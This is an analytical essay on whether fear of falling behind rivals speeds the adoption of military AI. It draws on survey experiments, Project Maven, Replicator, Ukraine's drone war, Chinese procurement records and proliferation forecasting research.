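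This evidence shows that people used the fear, but the fear may still have made a difference. The services had competed just as hard in 1956, so their rivalry alone can't explain why the Polaris schedule was brought forward within months of October 1957. The change that autumn was that more legislators and voters believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Service rivalry better explains how the money was spent. The Navy had a missile programme ready to accelerate, and it didn't want the Air Force to control every long-range nuclear weapon.

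During the missile gap, therefore, the president was one of the less frightened people in Washington, and others' fear affected him largely through political pressure. A researcher might conclude from his private papers alone that fear had little to do with Polaris, and would probably overrate its role from speeches in Congress alone.

### Asking the public

Researchers can also create a little of this fear in survey experiments. They tell one randomly chosen group that a rival is developing a weapon, tell another group nothing about rivals, and compare how many people in each group support developing it. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, any reliable difference in their answers should come from the information.

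In 2016, Horowitz published an early experiment on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Among Americans who received no extra information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Lushenko cites the experiment in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) as evidence that international competition can increase support for both developing and using autonomous weapons. The Colgate Maroon-News article *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying people's moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing the technology.

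The political scientist Charli Carpenter attacked the experiment's method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had tested conditions that favoured the weapons, such as when they protect American troops, but none in which robots run amok or kill civilians. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he wanted to learn how political arguments change opinion, which requires giving people the arguments. He acknowledged that his respondents were a convenience sample, not a representative one.

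Horowitz's reply is persuasive on the question of fear, since governments do tell voters about rivals. But opponents also speak in a real debate, so a one-sided prompt probably exaggerates the effect.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, repeated the test with 2,500 Americans, who by then knew more about AI. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. Fear of falling behind a rival can't easily explain the second result. People may take any other country's programme as a sign that the weapon works or is becoming respectable.

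In the same experiment, competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI weapons. A public that fears falling behind may therefore want both the weapons and a treaty limiting them, and politicians could cite that fear to argue for either.

Two American polls suggest how large the effect might be, although neither randomly assigned information about rivals:

- Brookings polled 2,000 internet users in August 2018. Support for developing AI for warfare was 30%, and rose to 45% if adversaries were already doing so.
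- In the 2025 Gallup poll that Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, describe, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and 53% did if other nations developed them first. Opposition fell from 48% to 32%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) gives the sample as 3,128 adults.

The increases of 15 and 14 percentage points are similar, even though AI changed a lot between the two polls. But Brookings asked the same people both questions in a row, which can suggest to them that the new detail should matter. The Gallup figures also compare answers to different questions, rather than answers from randomly chosen groups. The polls show that many people say a rival's programme would change their minds, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

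Support for developing a weapon is also different from support for using it. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found that the type of enemy had no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons. A voter may want their country to have a weapon because a rival is building it, but support its use regardless of the type of enemy.

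### Nine countries and an unexpected result

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point of perceived risk from AI was associated with 0.10 points more support (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12), or 0.13 in standardised terms. The researchers had predicted that people who saw AI as risky would be less supportive.

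They suggest that some people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. That would be fear of falling behind, but the survey did not measure it. Its questions about risk covered unemployment, loss of control, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, and none mentioned a rival. People who follow AI closely may also rate both its risks and its military value highly. Or some respondents may give high ratings to most things. Confidence in the international order was also associated with 0.10 points more support, although the researchers had expected it to reduce support.

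The correlation is small. Other things equal, a person who gave the highest answers on risk would be only 0.6 points more supportive than one who gave the lowest. The same comparison for belief in AI's benefits gives a difference of 2.7 points.

The questions about particular countries come closer to measuring fear of a rival. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Distrust of China had no clear link to support anywhere, even in Taiwan. These are correlations too, and people can distrust Russia without believing that it leads in AI.

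### Asking officers

Studies of officers are more relevant than studies of voters, because voters don't choose which weapons reach a battalion. In October 2023 Lushenko ran an experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about the Army using a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they would trust the technology. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including which other country was adopting the technology (China, Russia, or one of four friendly countries). *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers.

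Lushenko expected officers to trust the technology more if an adversary was also adopting it, but this is not one of the seven hypotheses, out of nine, that he lists as supported. Officers cared more about whether the technology worked and who supervised it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust was 0.11 higher at the highest level of precision than at the lowest, and about 0.07 higher when AI was used to gather intelligence instead of to strike targets. They trusted the technology less without regulation, even when they read that China or Russia was adopting it.

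This result doesn't show that officers are indifferent to rivals. Every scenario already involved a war against a "peer adversary", so even officers who read that France was the other adopter had a dangerous enemy in mind. With so few officers, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. More importantly, it measured whether officers trusted a weapon, which is different from whether they wanted it.

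In a separate experiment at the same colleges, Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found that officers supported some battlefield AI under machine supervision more than they trusted it. Officers with a "fear of missing out", meaning that they thought other countries' adoption compelled the United States to adopt AI too, also tended to trust AI more. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned the fear at random, and enthusiasm for AI could produce both attitudes.

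### From support to budgets and equipment

Even a large effect on opinion would establish only the first step towards fielding. There is some experimental evidence for the next step, support for military spending. DiGiuseppe, Aspide and Becker (2024), in *Threats and the Public Constraint on Military Spending*, gave Italians information about security threats a few weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and found that it increased support for military spending. When they questioned the same people again three weeks after the invasion, the answers were consistent with the experimental result. But opposition to military spending in Italy remained high, and the study measured opinions rather than actual spending.

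None of these surveys tracked whether a change in opinion led to a contract and the delivery of a weapon. An experiment could get closer by giving procurement officials a fixed budget, randomly varying what they are told about a rival's progress, and asking them to choose between developing a new weapon, buying an existing one and training troops. It would still not measure delays like the years of testing that held up Atlas.

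Many voters also distinguish between starting work on a weapon and fielding it. A poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted research without deployment (ITIF, 2026). When asked whether the United States should research and develop them, partly to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them, 71% agreed. A government that followed this majority could start programmes because of its rivals without fielding any weapons.

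## Military AI since 2017: what the fear has and has not moved

In April 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, set up a small team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Its work, Project Maven, became the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work wrote that the armed forces had to "move much faster" to keep their advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", which he didn't name.

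The team's first job had little to do with catching up with a rival. Drones over Iraq and Syria were filming far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to pick out objects for them. An official account from what is now the Department of War mentions 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State. The team began with six people, and its tools were in use against Islamic State by the end of the year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contrasted this speed with that of most defence programmes, which take years or decades to reach a battlefield.

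Robert Work had argued for years that the United States needed new technology to stay ahead of China and Russia, so fear of rivals probably helped to start Project Maven. But the video, the users and the urgency came from the war against Islamic State, which had no lead in AI. The hunt for al-Qaeda played much the same role for the armed Predator.

China's State Council released its national AI plan in July 2017. In the plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. That is close to fear of falling behind, although the council described its competitors only as "the world's major developed countries". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017, which some observers later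 called China's "Sputnik moment". The council finished its plan on 8 July, so work on such a broad document must have begun well before the match.

The plan is also mostly about the civilian economy. Its goals are to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It covers national defence alongside medicine, manufacturing and city management, and none of the three goals sets a date for equipping a military unit.

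Maven reached its first users in about eight months but took more than nine years to reach 100,000. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in it, and Google let its contract lapse. In October 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up the programme's move to new offices (Demarest, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, 2022). By September 2026 over 100,000 people used the current version, which Palantir supplies (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

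### Replicator's two years

Replicator is a better test of fear of a rival, because officials named the rival at the start. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. Shephard Media's *US Replicator drone programme enters second year facing uncertainties and challenges* describes the purpose as competing better with China. Hicks wanted the drones to offset China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and troops, much as the Pentagon had wanted precision weapons to offset Soviet tanks in the 1970s.

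By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones instead of thousands. The exact number is secret, but the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion, according to Responsible Statecraft. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, said at a Brookings event that "hundreds" had been delivered and "thousands more" were "on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). Maher's (2025) headline quotes him as saying "mission accomplished". Other defenders told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's main achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys such systems. That may be true, but Hicks had set a target for how many drones to field.

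At least some of the drones reached troops. An official told a conference that a customer had received and fielded hundreds of Switchblades, a loitering munition (Aviation Today, 2025).

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed two Replicator officials for his Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He explains that Hicks gave Replicator no budget of its own because she thought this would avoid new bureaucracy. The money therefore came from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of the drones were Switchblades, which were managed by two offices, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. Each Switchblade cost roughly $100,000, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

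Two years is quick by the Pentagon's usual standards, though. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) gives a typical range of five to ten years from concept to deployment.

| System | Starting point | Stage reached | Time |
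|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | Contract, 1992 | First system fielded, 2008 | 16 years |
| MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter | Contract, 2012 | Cleared for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
| Replicator | Announcement, August 2023 | Hundreds of drones, August 2025 | 2 years |
| Maven | Founding memo, April 2017 | First use against Islamic State, late 2017 | About 8 months |

The comparison makes Replicator look better than it should, because engineers had to invent much of THAAD, while the Switchblade 600 had been on the market since 2020. Fear of China may have helped the Pentagon buy an existing weapon faster, but Replicator provides little evidence on whether fear can speed up the development of a new one.

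In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times. A different programme, Drone Dominance, then set out to buy small first-person-view drones in bulk. By summer 2026 one American company had delivered 2,400 and another supplier 2,000, but component shortages delayed others, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Together, those deliveries were about half of the roughly 9,000 drones that Ukraine uses each day, by Steckler's figures. The Pentagon's drone numbers grew partly because it was now buying simpler machines that depend on a pilot.

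### A race without a named rival

The AI strategy memo of January 2026 refers to a "race" but never mentions China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to treat obstacles "as if we were at war". He created a monthly board with the power to waive any requirement not set by law, and gave officials seven days to justify refusing a request for data.

The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI in early 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them heavily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from another official. One week's users can't outnumber the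 total to date, so at least one figure is wrong or counts something else. Either way, this is one of the fastest expansions of any technology in the department's history.

The strategy may not have caused this. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a month before Hegseth signed the memo, and people use it largely for office work. Google had already built the site's first model for civilian customers. ChatGPT and Grok joined only in August 2026, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, warned in September that the site was short of computing power. The case fits the view that access sets the pace of adoption at least as well as the view that rivalry does.

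Weapons and command systems moved more slowly. In late June, near the end of the six months that Hegseth had allowed for first demonstrations, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, still described an AI targeting tool as an aim. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

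Hegseth's department published a new National Defense Strategy on 23 January 2026, two weeks after the AI memo. The 2022 version had called China the "pacing challenge". The new one put the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first, which Army Times (2026) described as replacing the long-standing goal of countering China. The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) still promises to deter China, but "through strength, not confrontation". Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) also noted the softer tone.

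The pressure for haste grew, although some of it should have eased if fear of China had been the main reason for it. In September Stanley dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone work under one headquarters.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a simple version of the claim that rivalry sets the pace. A government can think war with China is less likely and still fear losing its lead in AI. Officials must also have drafted the memo and the strategy at about the same time, so the ranking can't have had much effect on the memo. A better test would be a revised estimate of a rival's strength, like the one in September 1961, when US intelligence sharply cut its count of Soviet missiles, but there is no comparable public estimate of Chinese military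 AI to revise.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command also has a deadline. A memo of 30 November calls for a first working version by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to authorise the command, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate some powers without waiting. If the Americans meet the deadline, their command will come 40 months after Ukraine's separate branch for drones.

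### AI in the war with Iran

American forces relied heavily on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, image recognition raised this to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000.

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about

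13,000 / 38 ≈ 342 a day.

On these figures the software could handle nearly fifteen times as many targets as the forces hit. Aircraft, munitions and human approval presumably limited the number of strikes, so even faster software would have added few more. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success. The military is also investigating an air strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers.

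Iran was not ahead of the United States in AI, so an Iranian lead can't explain why the Americans used Maven so heavily. Iran was ahead in cheap long-range attack drones, and the Americans copied its Shahed drone. SpektreWorks, a company that may have only 15 employees, based its LUCAS drone on the Shahed and won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

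LUCAS is the best American example in this period of a quick response to an enemy's lead, but the contract came nearly three years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022. Most of the delay came before the contract, even though Hicks had promised thousands of cheap drones in August 2023. The Pentagon may have copied the Shahed only because it had seen it work, which would be a demonstration effect rather than a result of fear.

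### Where the time goes

Steckler sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the US armed forces into eight groups, roughly in the order a new system meets them, and judges which obstacles a major war would remove.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The best object detectors that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
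| Culture | The Army kept a failing drone programme for a decade | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared one Replicator drone | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Most opposition disappears |
| Industry | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output grows, but missing parts stay missing |
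| Testing | Fire Scout needed six more years after its first flight | Shorter tests, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | Units need new training, tactics, spare parts and rules for sharing airspace | Still takes months or years |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | Some human delay remains |

Fear of a rival could plausibly lower the same barriers that war does, though less. Steckler, for example, credits competition with China, together with the war in Ukraine, for the political will behind two bills to speed up defence procurement, parts of which became law in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The later barriers depend less on anyone's permission. Soldiers may not trust a drone, for instance, even if Hegseth orders their unit to accept it.

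Suppose, using invented figures, that a new drone needs three years for approval and contracts, three for engineering and tests, and four for training and reorganisation. If fear cuts approval and contracts to one year, the first unit gets its drone after about four years instead of six, which shortens the wait by a third. Full use comes after eight years instead of ten, a reduction of only a fifth.

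The Army's experience with the Shadow, a surveillance drone, fits this pattern. In Iraq from 2006, an aviation brigade teamed a special task force's drones with Apache helicopters, and the brigade's commander said the pairing raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with Shadows as standard practice. But the Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that Apaches could. Some units left their drones behind when they deployed. Commanders had little reason to report failure, and the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The programme did not end until 2025.

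In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the US Army's aviation centre, rejected a larger drone force. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said. By then Russian drones had been finding targets for artillery in eastern Ukraine for two years. Russia's lead was visible, but the Army's aviators apparently did not think it mattered much.

Danger can even delay adoption. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI software update because nobody was sure how it would behave in combat. Urgent requests for mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq went unmet for years, even though roadside bombs were killing American troops there.

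Steckler's account is useful because he asked people who had worked inside the system. But he did not measure how long each barrier lasts, and he chose mostly examples of delay, so his examples can't show whether bureaucracy causes more delay than training does. A study that followed every American drone programme since 2017, including little-known ones, could answer that question.

### Ukraine and Russia: autonomy as an answer to jamming

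In Ukraine, the reason for adding AI to drones is jamming. When jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, a drone with guidance software can keep flying towards the target its pilot has chosen. Steckler cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300.

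Suppose the drone itself costs $500. Taking the middle of each range, the cost of getting one drone to its target is

without the module: 500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,300

with the module: 800 / 0.75 ≈ $1,070.

Because the enemy has jammers, an army would want the module at that price even if the enemy had nothing like it.

The war has also removed obstacles that fear alone did not. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a drone fails, "we simply stop using it". Even in Ukraine, senior officials at first resisted first-person-view and fibre-optic drones, which they saw as crude, but they accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground.

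After four years of full-scale war in Ukraine, software can guide a drone at the end of its flight but cannot yet reliably replace the pilot. Every unmanned system in Ukraine needs at least one human pilot, according to Steckler, and the country trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, which makes the $300 module, called the state of drone swarms "overstated".

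Russia has also moved quickly, with less access to technology. According to Ruzic, the makers of its Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000, respond to soldiers' complaints within weeks. They use smuggled Western components, including Nvidia processors. Ruzic concludes that constraints make armies more lethal, but he admits that shortages can also weaken them. Iraq and North Korea faced many constraints in the 1990s and did not build good precision weapons. Unlike them, Russia has a large arms industry and can test each change in battle.

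### What outsiders can see of China

Much of the American fear concerns China, whose military AI is far harder to observe than Ukraine's. The best public evidence comes from contracts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. A later CSET study found over 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The studies used different search methods, so their figures don't establish an eightfold increase.

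The contracts show that China's armed forces are spending money on AI and that many of their suppliers are outside the traditional arms industry, but not which systems work or how many units have them. Secret purchases are also missing. A record of US contracts from 2024 would likewise have overstated Replicator's progress, because thousands of the drones were on order but not delivered.

Ruzic argues that China combines advanced technology with fast adoption because it channels civilian AI into military use and faces less oversight. He acknowledges that Chinese institutions are opaque and that he inferred this from public signs, such as a March 2026 exercise off Zhuhai in which a group of unmanned boats patrolled and intercepted targets together. Like announcements and demonstrations, such exercises are limited evidence of adoption. The Pentagon has also displayed drone swarms, but few have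 entered service. Ruzic also exaggerates China's resources when he credits it with "unlimited defense budgets".

Chinese experts seem less confident than Ruzic. In 2024 CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found concerns about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing, much the same problems that trouble the Pentagon. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent combat experience to use in training its software or its officers. Each side can see the other's plans and exercises but knows its own delays firsthand, which could easily leave both believing they are behind.

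### Threatened states and rich ones

If close rivals make states adopt military AI faster, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan should be ahead of equally rich countries with less threatening neighbors. The Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, which published the collection *The Very Long Game* in 2024, has made such comparisons easier with studies of 25 countries under common headings, from ideas and funding to fielding and training. But different experts wrote the chapters, and the chapters don't date the same milestone for each country, such as the first unit equipped, which is needed for a survival model.

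Israel best fits the prediction that fear of falling behind a rival speeds up adoption. Its army used AI systems to propose targets on a large scale in Gaza from October 2023. But Hamas had no comparable software, and Israel has an unusually strong technology industry with close ties to military intelligence. South Korea also has a hostile neighbour, but its interest in unmanned systems comes in large part from a low birth rate, which cut its armed forces by about a fifth in six years.

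Taiwan is a poor fit for the idea that fear of a rival speeds up adoption. Few rich countries face a clearer threat than Taiwan does from China, which leads the world in making small drones. Yet in 2024 Taiwan made only about 10,000 drones, against a goal of 180,000 a year by 2028. Its manufacturers avoid Chinese parts, which raises their costs, and they have had few large orders. Singapore has no declared enemy, but in 2022 it created a fourth branch of its armed forces for digital technology and intelligence.

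Britain has sped up largely to help Ukraine. Ruzic reports that it sent Ukraine 10,000 drones in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025, and that a British minister wants to cut procurement times from six years to two. Five countries are too few to settle the question, but they don't suggest that a close rival is either necessary or sufficient for a state to adopt military technology quickly.

### Is it an arms race?

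Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in 2021 that the label "arms race" did not fit AI. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending or arsenals grow unusually fast in response to each other, and AI then accounted for a tiny share of defence budgets. He was more worried that countries would cut corners on safety to field AI first.

People who think the race is real can point to much that has happened since. American defence spending reached a record of about $1 trillion in 2026, and President Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027. Investors put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a decade earlier. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), and the Marine Corps widened its access to Maven in October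 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Judging military AI by Replicator's record in August 2025 would miss most of these developments.

Sceptics can answer that much of this money isn't for AI. The 2027 request includes $4.2 billion for the Pentagon's AI computing infrastructure, less than 0.3% of the total, although other parts of the budget also include AI spending. And most of the AI that the armed forces have fielded is software for desk work, while autonomous weapons remain rare.

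The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different products. Commercial software has spread through the US armed forces within months, but autonomous drones have not. It is hard to find a product in either group that reached troops sooner because a rival was ahead. Maven was first used in a war against militants, GenAI.mil was introduced in offices, and LUCAS copied a weapon that Iran had shown to be cheap and useful. Replicator, the programme that officials tied most closely to China, missed its target.

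Scharre's concern about safety now looks more justified. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts of about 74% in the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office and 80% in its budget. The cuts can't simply be attributed to fear of China, because he presented them partly as a way to save money. But officials who believe they are in a race have another reason to skip tests. Skipping tests could bring the first delivery forward and still delay full use, because soldiers stop using equipment that fails them.

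The United States and China have also begun to discuss limits. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. The Pentagon issued its deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command later that month.

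## What this means for forecasting military AI

Even if rivalry with China speeds up America's adoption of military AI, knowing this may be of little help in forecasting whether the Autonomous Warfare Command will be working by October 2027.

### Why a real cause can be a poor predictor

Suppose researchers collect 1,500 cases, each of them a state that doesn't yet have a particular weapon, and follow each for five years. These figures are invented:

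| | Cases | Fielded the weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders feared falling behind | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Leaders did not | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Frightened states are twice as likely to field the weapon, and if the cases are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million samples. But predicting that every frightened state will field the weapon, and that no other state will, gets 1,000 cases right, while predicting that no state will field it gets 1,300 right.

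It is better to forecast probabilities. A common way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives every case the overall rate of 13.3% scores 0.1156. One who gives 20% to the frightened states and 10% to the others scores 0.1133, which is only 2% better.

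Researchers who study civil war have run into this problem too. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, complained that their field had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about when conflicts would begin. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), by forecasters who worked on an American early-warning system, illustrates the problem. They fitted a model to data for 1999 and used it to forecast civil wars over the next decade, in which there were 40. When they treated any probability above 0.5 as a warning, they correctly predicted two of the wars and raised no false alarms. At a threshold of 0.1 they predicted 15 but raised 245 false alarms, so only about one warning in 17 was right.

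Part of the problem was that many of the causes in the model hardly ever change. Mountains may help explain why a country is prone to civil war, but not why a war starts in a particular year. Rivalry has the same drawback. India and Pakistan have been enemies since 1947, but that can't be used to predict the year in which either will field a new weapon. The forecasters did much better with records of protests and clashes, which change quickly. With these, they correctly predicted 199 of 286 conflict onsets, with 33 false alarms, although they had not given an especially high probability to any of the four civil wars that began in their test period. For military AI, the equivalent of protest data would be records of signed contracts, completed tests and trained crews.

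An average effect can also mislead forecasters. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, advise researchers to calculate an effect separately for each country, because the average may describe few of them well. For example, a rival's lead might triple the hazard of adoption for a rich state with its own arms industry and have no effect on a poor one. A forecast based on the average would then underestimate the effect on the rich state and overestimate it for the poor one.

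### What nuclear forecasts got wrong

Nuclear weapons have attracted more of this research than any other military technology. In *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation* (Bell 2016), Mark Bell took the causes that earlier statistical studies had proposed, 31 variables in all, and put them through three tests:

- **Extreme bounds analysis** estimates a variable's effect again and again, each time alongside a different set of other variables. An effect that often vanishes or changes sign is fragile.
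- **Cross-validation** hides some cases, fits the model to the rest and then checks how well it predicts the hidden ones.
- **Random forests** combine many decision trees, each of which splits the cases by a series of questions, such as whether a state is rich and whether it has a nuclear-armed enemy. They can pick up combinations of causes that an ordinary regression misses.

Solingen and Malnight (2023) report in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The existing models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

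Many measures of threat performed poorly. Bell suggested that this is because a threat's effect on decisions about nuclear weapons depends on how a country's elite perceives it. Ogarkov's alarm about precision weapons fits this explanation, since the politicians above him did not share it to the same degree. Bell also warned that a weak correlation doesn't prove that a variable has no effect. There are more explanations for proliferation than cases of it, so a real cause could easily fail all three tests.

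Solingen and Malnight accept most of this but think the 31 variables omit the most useful one, which is whether the ruling coalition wants to open the country to the world economy. They argue that since the 1970s, governments that did so have tended to give up nuclear weapons. Bell did not test this theory, which is Solingen's own. Still, it gives forecasters a reason to ask who in a government is afraid and what else those people want.

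*The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) examines whether the causes of proliferation have stayed the same since 1945. Kaplow fitted models to data from one period, tested them on other periods, then shifted the first period forward and repeated the process. If the causes had stayed the same, a model built on the early Cold War should have predicted later decades about as well as one built on later data. Kaplow found that the causes had changed. He had expected this because nuclear technology had become easier to get, the strategic situation had changed and states had built a system of treaties against proliferation.

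If the forces behind the adoption of one weapon changed within a lifetime, forecasters can't rely on a single number for the effect of fear, or assume that an estimate from the missile race of the 1950s applies to AI. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, looked instead for "triggers", the conditions under which a state that could build nuclear weapons starts a full programme to do so. Many states will soon be in a similar position with military AI, because they will have a drone industry and good commercial software but no autonomous units.

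*Nuclear Futures* (Yusuf 2016) found that experts had consistently predicted far more nuclear proliferation than occurred, and that independent experts were further off than intelligence agencies. One cause in the early Cold War was that forecasters put too much emphasis on technology. Many states that could have built a bomb never did, which is a reason to be cautious about the view that capacity sets the pace of adoption.

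But forecasters can learn. Miller (2021) reviewed nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. About 80% of those that could be checked were correct, and the assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s. Miller attributes the improvement to lessons from the early failures. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that specialists also beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

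### Checking a real forecast

Craig used his model of military cyber units to list the five states most likely to create one next. His data end in 2017, so we can compare the list with what has happened since.

| Country | Probability from the model | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 0.853 | Public evidence of a dedicated unit is unclear |
| Slovakia | 0.835 | Military intelligence runs a cyber defence centre |
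| Czech Republic | 0.795 | The army had a cyber command by early 2020 |
| Croatia | 0.681 | The defence ministry announced a cyber command in 2019 |
| Ireland | 0.629 | A government commission recommended a cyber command in February 2022 |

The Czech Republic and Croatia count as successes, and both moved quickly. Whether Slovakia counts depends on the definition, because Craig did not search the websites of intelligence agencies. Ireland had still not moved past recommendations more than four years after his data ended.

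These forecasts are hard to score because they have no deadline. The figure for Serbia is the model's estimate, about 85%, of the probability that a state like Serbia would already have had a unit in 2017, not the chance that Serbia would create one by 2020. The five most likely "next adopters" are therefore also the model's five biggest false positives as of 2017.

Two quick successes out of five might also be luck. Among the 95 countries in Craig's study of cyberattack victims, states without a cyber unit created one at a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, there is about an 11% chance that at least two of five randomly chosen states would create a unit within three years. But many European armed forces were setting up cyber units in those years, so the rate in Europe may have been higher. If it was 10% a year, the chance rises to about 41%.

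Even a perfect score would not have shown that fear of falling behind drives adoption. Ireland has no obvious military rival, so its high probability must come mostly from other variables in the model, such as programming skill and exports of IT services. The Czech Republic, Slovakia and Croatia all belong to NATO, so they fit Kostyuk's argument about help from allies just as well as they fit the argument about rivals.

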